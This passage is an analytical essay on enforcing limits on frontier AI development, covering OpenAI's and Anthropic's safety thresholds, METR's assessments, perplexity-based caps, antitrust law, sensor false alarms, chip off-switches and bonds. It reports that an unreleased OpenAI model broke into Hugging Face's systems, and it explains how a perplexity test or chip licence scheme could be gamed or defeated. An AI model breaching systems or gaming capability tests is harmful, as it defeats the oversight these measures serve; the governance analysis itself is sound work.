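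OpenAI came closest to carrying out a promise to stop. On August 18, 2026, it reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for hacking ability. Another unreleased OpenAI model had recently breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release, and put its largest planned training run on hold. Its safety lead, Mia Glaese, said the company was "very far from everything running back to normal," according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

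So a company will sometimes accept real losses without an outside penalty. It is less clear how much the written promise contributed, because a company whose model has just broken into another firm's computers has many other reasons to slow down. OpenAI also announced that it was rewriting the framework, now that its models were reaching the thresholds in it (Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026)). The new rules may well be stricter, but both companies revised their rules as their models approached the thresholds they had set, which is when a rival would most want those rules to stay fixed.

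A severe penalty could make a company keep its commitments only if someone outside the company controlled the penalty. It would also have to ignore trivial breaches. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had finished a round of safety tests three days later than its own policy allowed. Software that enforced the policy literally would have counted this as a violation.

### The dispute over Anthropic's research threshold

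Anthropic's current policy treats AI that greatly speeds up AI research as a major danger, because every other dangerous ability could then arrive very quickly. One way to meet the policy's threshold for such AI is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" progress at twice the earlier rate. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, models gain ninefold overall. Doubling the rate would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain.

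Anthropic must compare the current pace with what it would expect without much help from AI and with the fastest sustained progress it saw before AI helped much. Automation must also plausibly have caused a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must be likely to lead to further acceleration. Anthropic revised this definition in April and July 2026, and concedes in the policy's change log that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize."

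METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent months examining Anthropic's internal data. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives the plausible range as about 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the speed-up.

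That estimate sits almost exactly on the threshold, and informed people disagreed about which side Anthropic was on:

- In its August risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2.
- METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company had crossed the line by July 15, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version, according to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. Even so, most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not yet crossed it by then.
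- Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded on November 6 that Anthropic had already crossed it. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity and had not seen the redacted evidence.
- On November 9, Anthropic wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain."

The next day, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. Its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a filing for its public share offering, bases this on "what we expect from future models" and the overall rate of progress, rather than on what the company had observed from current models. Zinner points out that this is consistent with the previous day's statement, which concerned a single model.

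Relying on expectations can give earlier warning than relying on benchmarks, which show faster progress only after the research behind it is finished. Anthropic admits that it has in the past recognized an acceleration only afterwards. But outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including forecasts for future models, on the grounds that it could speed up competitors. METR, which had access to this evidence, found that much of it could plausibly be read in several ways. In May, METR (2026) had already criticized an earlier Anthropic report for resting part of its case on a staff survey that was too small and too loosely worded to show much about the risk.

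Suppose several companies had agreed never to exceed twice the old rate, and had tied a penalty to an estimate as uncertain as METR's. If the range from 1.3 to 3 covers 90% of the likely error, a company whose true rate was 1.7 would appear to exceed 2 about 26% of the time, and one whose true rate was 2.3 would appear to do so about 71% of the time. By the earlier formula, a penalty that left each company with a payoff of 1.7 would be enough to deter cheating, and complying would be worth 2.66. If the penalty instead left each company with a loss of 100, complying would be worth about −24.

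A more severe penalty would probably also have changed what Anthropic said. Meeting the threshold commits it to more security research, closer monitoring of its own AI development and reports with outside review. Its promises to delay might apply too, but they concern a model that has crossed the threshold, and Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications." A company can admit to crossing a threshold when these are the consequences. If the admission would have shut down the whole industry, the same executives would likely have found reasons to wait for more evidence, since what they had was ambiguous. Andreoni expected the same reluctance from juries, but here the company itself decides whether it has crossed the threshold.

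### Plans to pace the whole industry

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the original filing that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators on its premises even if no other company does, but wants the rest of its pacing plans to apply to everyone. By the same reading, Anthropic's business plan depends on using AI to improve AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. The temptation to break a pacing agreement would therefore be very strong.

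In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation for the leading developers. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to Donald Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture," meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to restrain.

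The waiting period applies whether or not a company has cheated, so it slows progress without anyone having to detect a breach. If a company would otherwise produce a much stronger model every six months, a 75-day wait would stretch each cycle from 183 days to 258 and slow the company by 29%. A regulator that wrongly classed a model as "much stronger" would delay its developer by two or three months.

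Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI suggested something closer to an arms limit. They want developers to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's November 2026 article *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. A company could pass each limit only after showing that it had adequate safeguards, and the limits would change over time. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using perplexity as the measure.

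Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and improving that to one in four lowers it to 4. Anyone with the model and a sample of text can calculate perplexity, which makes it far more precise than a judgment about research speed.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by publishing the company's own figures and offering to work together on the idea. But he argued that perplexity doesn't capture much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Such training can make a model much better at difficult tasks without making it better at predicting ordinary text. OpenAI paused this kind of training in August while it strengthened its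 safeguards.

For example, a company could game a perplexity test by halving every probability its model gives and spreading the remainder evenly over the model's whole vocabulary. This would raise a perplexity of 4 to almost 8, making the model look much weaker without changing how it ranked the possible next words. The company could undo the change after the test with a line of code. Inspectors with access to the software would probably catch such a crude trick, but they would have more trouble with a model whose strength came from reinforcement learning, because the company would not have falsified anything.

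The measure can also produce false positives. If the test text leaks onto the internet and into a company's training data, the model will partly memorize it and predict it unusually well. Its perplexity could then fall below the limit even though its abilities have not changed.

A severe automatic penalty would make both problems worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the test catches 10% of the companies that go beyond the intended limit and wrongly flags 5% of the rounds in which everyone complies. To deter cheating, the penalty would have to leave every company with a payoff of −33, and the expected payoff from complying would be 1.2, barely more than with no agreement. If false alarms rose to 6%, the penalty payoff would have to be −42, and complying would yield only 0.3. Companies facing such a penalty would also work hard on abilities the test did not measure. A perplexity limit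 seems much better suited to starting a safety review, as Altman and Brockman propose, than to triggering a penalty, because reviewing a harmless model wastes only time.

### Competition law

Antitrust law might bar companies from punishing one another. In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts usually condemn an agreement among competitors that only limits output, without asking whether its purpose was good. A court could see a joint promise to hold back better models as such an agreement.

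Good intentions are a weak defense in antitrust cases. In 1941 the Supreme Court ruled against a guild of dress designers that refused to supply shops selling copied designs and fined members who broke its rules. The designers said they were fighting piracy, but the Court would not let them set up a private system of enforcement. In 1978 it ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court held that believing competition itself is dangerous does not justify suppressing it.

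Courts often treat technical safety standards more leniently, so a narrow agreement on testing might survive a legal challenge. A contract that shut down every signatory's training after one company's breach would be much harder to defend. Anthropic's promises about its competitors carry less legal risk because it makes them unilaterally, which also means it can withdraw them without other companies' agreement.

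Legislation would remove most of the legal problem, and American companies are generally allowed to lobby together for a law even when they could not legally agree to the same terms in a contract. But a government that could enforce the rules could fine the offender or halt its training instead, so it would have little reason to ruin the companies that had complied.

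## Ways to reduce the harm of a false trigger

States that cannot rely on a court to fine an offender may still want a penalty that falls on all of them. They can decide how many sensors must detect a violation before the penalty is triggered, how long it takes to take effect, who may stop it and how much damage it does. Most changes that make accidents rarer or less harmful also give a state that cheats a new way to avoid the penalty.

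### Confirmation by a second sensor

Suppose the penalty is a loss of 100 and each sensor has a 90% detection rate (d) and a 1% false-alarm rate (e), as in the earlier examples. If the penalty fires only when two sensors agree, and their errors are independent, the rates become

d = 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81

e = 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

False alarms become 100 times rarer, while the chance of detecting cheating falls by only a tenth. The value of complying rises from 1.97 to 2.99. The penalty causes the same loss if it is triggered, and a state that cheats can still expect a payoff of about −80, so the threat remains credible.

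Two real sensors often share a cause of error, such as a software bug or an unusual workload that triggers both. In the table, each sensor still has a 1% false-alarm rate, but some of its false alarms have a cause that also sets off the other.

| Sensors | Combined false-alarm rate | Chance of a false trigger over 50 yearly rounds | Value of complying |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1% | 39% | 1.97 |
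| Two, no shared causes | 0.01% | 0.5% | 2.99 |
| Two, 10% of false alarms shared | 0.11% | 5% | 2.89 |
| Two, 50% shared | 0.50% | 22% | 2.48 |
| Two, 90% shared | 0.90% | 36% | 2.07 |

If only a tenth of the alarms have a shared cause, false triggers are 11 times as common as with independent sensors. If nine-tenths do, the second sensor adds almost no protection against them.

Two power meters at a data center would probably be close to the bottom row, because the same climate simulation would fool both. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing such as this. Ansari found no published false-positive rates for this kind of detection. Software that also looks at network traffic and chip activity has identified AI training with 95% accuracy, but only where operators cooperated. If such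 software had a 5% false-alarm rate, complying would be worth −2.15 with one detector and a loss of 100.

If two sensors must agree, a cheat can also avoid the penalty by fooling only one of them. Designers could install three sensors and trigger the penalty when any two detect a breach. If the sensors' errors are independent, this would catch 97% of breaches and raise false alarms 0.03% of the time, which is better than a single sensor on both counts. The sensors also need different operators, because a state that has cheated will not confirm its own breach.

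### Delay and reversible suspension

Delaying the penalty after an alarm gives inspectors time to find an error. The delay can be much longer than a missile warning allows, since a large training run can take weeks. It makes a false trigger less likely but does not reduce the damage if one occurs, and it weakens deterrence if a cheating state can finish its run before the penalty arrives. It also gives the two states time to agree to cancel the penalty, as Farrell and Maskin's argument about renegotiation suggests they would.

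Pausing the chips as soon as the alarm sounds would stop a cheating state from finishing while inspectors check the alarm. Suppose a pause leaves each state with a payoff of 2.9 for that round, and inspectors clear 95% of false alarms before the destructive penalty is due. With one sensor and a loss of 100 from the penalty, the expected payoff from complying rises from 1.97 to 2.95.

The suspension could also be the whole penalty. With a 90% detection rate, a slightly longer suspension that left each state with 2.7 would be enough to deter cheating, because cheating would be worth 2.93 and complying almost 3. With a 2% detection rate, the penalty has to leave each state with −193, which no ordinary suspension would do.

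As with Plan A's chip codes, governments could lift a suspension too easily after a real breach. They could set a minimum suspension of, say, 30 days, but it would also apply after a false alarm.

Some of the harm would be permanent even if every chip restarted. CT scanners and air-traffic radar systems contain NVIDIA processors, according to the company's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. An AI treaty could exempt such equipment, but a long shutdown of data centers would still hurt people who depend on services that run there.

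### A human veto

A veto lowers the false-alarm rate if its holder can recognize mistakes, but it doesn't reduce the loss from a false trigger that still goes through. It also brings back the problem that the machine was supposed to solve. After a real breach, the victim would prefer a payoff of 0 to −100, so it would use the veto. The cheater would use it even more readily, so cheating would become attractive again.

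An outside arbiter might be stricter because it would not lose its own data centers, but even a fairly lenient one could deter cheating. If it stopped 90% of false alarms but also let half of all detected breaches go unpunished, the effective detection rate would fall to 45% and the effective false-alarm rate to 0.1%. Complying would then be worth 2.90, while cheating would be worth −42.

However, the arbiter would face unusual pressure. In an ordinary trial the victim argues for punishment, but here the cheat and the victim would both ask for mercy, and two great powers could offer the arbiter a great deal in return. If the arbiter's own economy depended on those data centers, it would want to spare them anyway.

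The agreement could limit the veto to technical errors, for instance by letting the arbiter cancel the penalty only if the sensor fails a test both sides chose beforehand. That rule might have worked for the faulty chip of June 1980, because the false warning reappeared when NORAD ran the same configuration again. It would have failed in November 1979, when nobody could reproduce the exact fault. It would also fail if a sensor correctly measured a climate simulation's power use but the software misclassified the simulation as AI training.

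The risk of a false penalty also depends on what happens if the arbiter does nothing. Under a veto, the penalty goes ahead unless the arbiter blocks it, and the Patriot crew's acceptance of its computer's mistake shows how easily people can fail to step in. Requiring the arbiter to approve each penalty would remove this danger, but a cheat could then escape punishment by cutting the arbiter's communications.

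### Graduated sanctions and forfeited bonds

Under graduated sanctions, the first alarm has mild consequences and repeated alarms have worse ones. Unlike in MAIM's escalation ladder, an agreement would set the steps. For example, a first alarm might slow the chips in both countries for a round, leaving each state with a payoff of 2. A second alarm in a row would suspend the agreement, leaving each with 1, and a third would leave each with −100.

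If errors are independent, three consecutive rounds of compliance have a one-in-a-million chance of all producing false alarms, while a state that cheated three times in a row would have a 73% chance of setting off all three alarms. But a broken sensor tends to repeat the same error, so inspectors would have to check or replace it after the first alarm.

The first step, a slowdown, deters cheating only if it takes away what the cheater gained. If the slowdown stops the forbidden run, cheating once is worth 2.3, compared with 2.99 for complying. If the cheater has already finished the run and loses only 1 to the slowdown, cheating is worth 4.1. Such a slowdown looks technically possible. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) describes simulations in which throttling cut a chip's performance on AI tasks by up to 80% without switching it off.

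A bond is a sum of money that each state deposits with an outside institution and forfeits after a breach. Forfeiting it moves wealth instead of destroying it, so a false alarm does less harm to the world as a whole, and a court could order a refund. The threat is also easier to believe, because the recipient will want to collect the money. For the same reason, the recipient should have no control over the sensors.

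A bond makes the penalty less wasteful, but it can't make up for a poor sensor. Suppose a state that cheats keeps its payoff of 5 but loses a bond if the trigger fires. With a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, a bond of about 2.25 is enough to deter cheating. If the detection rate is only 2%, the bond has to be 200. Each state then loses an average of 2 a round to false alarms, which cancels the benefit of the agreement.

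A great power that posted a bond might also try to seize the money back, or might value victory more than any sum it could plausibly deposit. Bonds therefore seem better suited to companies, which are subject to courts and have less to gain.

### Chip off-switches and expiring licences

Several of these designs assume that someone can stop and restart a rival's chips. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, describes how this could work. Manufacturers would scatter thousands of small "security blocks" across each chip, each controlling some simple but essential function. Authorization would take four steps:

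1. A block generates a random number that it will use only once, and sends it to an authorizer.
2. The authorizer signs the number with a secret key. The signed number is a licence.
3. The block checks the signature and adds a fixed amount to its usage allowance.
4. Each computing operation that the block controls reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops working and the chip can no longer compute properly.

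The random number prevents the owner from reusing an old licence. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Even 10,000 blocks would add only about 0.5% to the area of a chip like Nvidia's H100.

As in Plan A, the chip stops unless it keeps receiving authorization, so a lost connection can shut it down. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, which would leave time to restore the link or deliver new licences by satellite or on a storage device. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), chips could check these licences offline and slow down instead of stopping when one expires.

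Long licences also give cheaters more computing time. At full rated speed, 100,000 H100s could perform about 6 × 10²⁵ operations in a week, which is 60 times the main training limit in MIRI's draft treaty. The chips would reach that limit in less than three hours. A licence short enough to prevent this would leave very little time to repair a broken link.

A long licence would not protect against a power cut either, because each block's allowance resets to zero when the chip is switched on. After a blackout, every affected chip would need new licences before it could work again. Petrie's example has a million chips with 1,000 blocks each, and each block receives two licences a day, which is about 23,000 licences a second in normal operation. After a regional blackout, a large share of the blocks would need licences at the same time, and they would get none if the blackout had also cut the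 link to the authorizer.

The secret key is another weak point. An attacker who destroyed every copy would permanently disable the chips, since the matching public key is part of the circuit and nobody can replace it. A thief who copied the secret key could issue unlimited licences, which would free a cheat from the penalty, or could destroy the originals and demand a ransom for each new licence. A government that discovered a theft might stop issuing licences to its rival because it no longer trusted the system.

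Backup copies of a key protect against its destruction but give thieves more to steal. If there are three complete copies, each with an independent 1% chance a year of being stolen and the same chance of being destroyed, the yearly chance that at least one is stolen is about 3%, while the chance that all three are destroyed is one in a million. Petrie also suggests requiring several parties to cooperate to use a key. If the key were instead split into three pieces with the same risks, and any two were enough to sign a licence, the yearly risk would be about 0.03% for a usable theft and about 0.03% for a permanent loss. Outside countries could hold the pieces, so that a mistake by one government could not stop the chips.

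This is a published design. Nvidia says that its processors "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors," and argues that such controls create single points of failure. Part of its objection concerns secret controls, which a treaty could avoid by making the switch public, but that would not help if a key were lost.

The technology that exists or is close to adoption is much more limited. It can show where a chip is, but that does not give anyone the power to switch it off. Nvidia offers optional software that lets data center operators monitor their chips, including their location (Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*). In mid-November, the US Senate was considering adding the Chip Security Act, which would require checks on where advanced chips are, to its annual defense bill. An industry group had called those checks "potentially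 infeasible," but a congressman said Nvidia had privately told him it could do them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop built-in controls on computing, and another four years to deploy them widely enough. A program that started now would finish between about mid-2032 and the end of 2034, and would not cover older chips. Engineers could add a simpler off-switch to existing chips' built-in software sooner, but Petrie warns that a skilled attacker with physical access might defeat it by attacking a single point.

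### Safe Pareto improvements

All the designs so far change the penalty the parties face. A safe Pareto improvement is meant to make the outcome milder without changing anyone's behavior. A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and none worse off. It is "safe" if this is true however the parties would have acted without it, so they don't need to predict what would have happened.

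*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) gives the example of two countries that both want an oil-rich desert. Each can either send an army to demand the land or hold back.

| | B demands | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| A demands | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| A holds back | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Each parliament leaves the choice to an expert commission. Before the commissions decide, the parliaments agree to forbid the use of armies, so that a country can demand the desert only by sending its leader. They also tell the commissions to treat a clash between the leaders as worth −3, the payoff of a war. The commissions face the same payoffs as before and should make the same choices, but a clash now gives each country 1 instead of causing a war. If each commission demands the desert a quarter of the time, they clash in one case out of 16, and each country's expected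 payoff rises from 0.75 to 1.

Two states with an AI agreement could similarly leave decisions about training to officials or AI agents who are rewarded as if a triggered penalty were a loss of 193, when it only ends the agreement and leaves each state with a payoff of 1. With a detection rate of 2% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the penalty would still deter them, and the expected payoff from complying would rise from 1.04 to 2.98.

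The arrangement works only if governments cannot bypass the people or machines they have appointed, because a government that overruled its agents could expect 4.92 from cheating. If detection were good enough to remove this temptation, ending the agreement would be a sufficient penalty without the pretend loss. Oesterheld and Conitzer similarly assume that the instructions are public and binding, and that each country's instruction applies only if the other gives a matching one.

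They also assume that the commissions will act the same way in two games with the same structure. This assumption can fail when the danger is part of the prize, as when drivers play Chicken to win their friends' admiration for risking their lives. Officials might also fear the real destruction of their country's data centers more than an equivalent number in a contract.

Another version lets the parties bargain as usual and replaces the outcome only if they fail to agree. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) calls this "renegotiation". DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, a plan for the Center on Long-Term Risk, gives an example in which two AI systems on the verge of war would simulate the war and accept the result instead of fighting.

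A party that no longer fears a real war may demand more. Suppose A starts demanding the desert every time, while B still does so a quarter of the time. B's expected payoff then falls from 0.75 to 0.25, even with the war removed, so B would be right to refuse the arrangement. DiGiovanni proposes offering the milder outcome only to a party that doesn't bargain harder because of it. B would then have to verify what A would have demanded otherwise, which might be possible if A were a program B could inspect but is very difficult if A is a government.

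The parties may also disagree about which improvement to adopt, because one version may favor A and another B. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that a party can often still gain by accepting whichever version the other proposes. But an AI system that has already committed to carrying out its threats may be unable to accept any version, so the order in which parties make commitments matters.

Many games have no safe Pareto improvement. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) reports that the original method worked in only about 6% of 350,000 randomly generated two-player games. A newer method that lets players pay each other worked in 46%, though in most of those games only one player could gain. Random games don't resemble treaties, so these figures are better for comparing the methods than for predicting how often two states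 could use either method.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld also propose selling an outsider the right to a payment whenever the players reach a bad outcome. States could adapt this by selling the right to collect forfeited bonds. If two states each posted a bond of 100 and a false alarm cost both their bonds in 1% of rounds, that right would be worth about 2 a round. The states could split the sale price and recover, on average, what false alarms cost them. The buyer would profit from every alarm, so the scheme would be safe only if the buyer could not tamper with the sensors.
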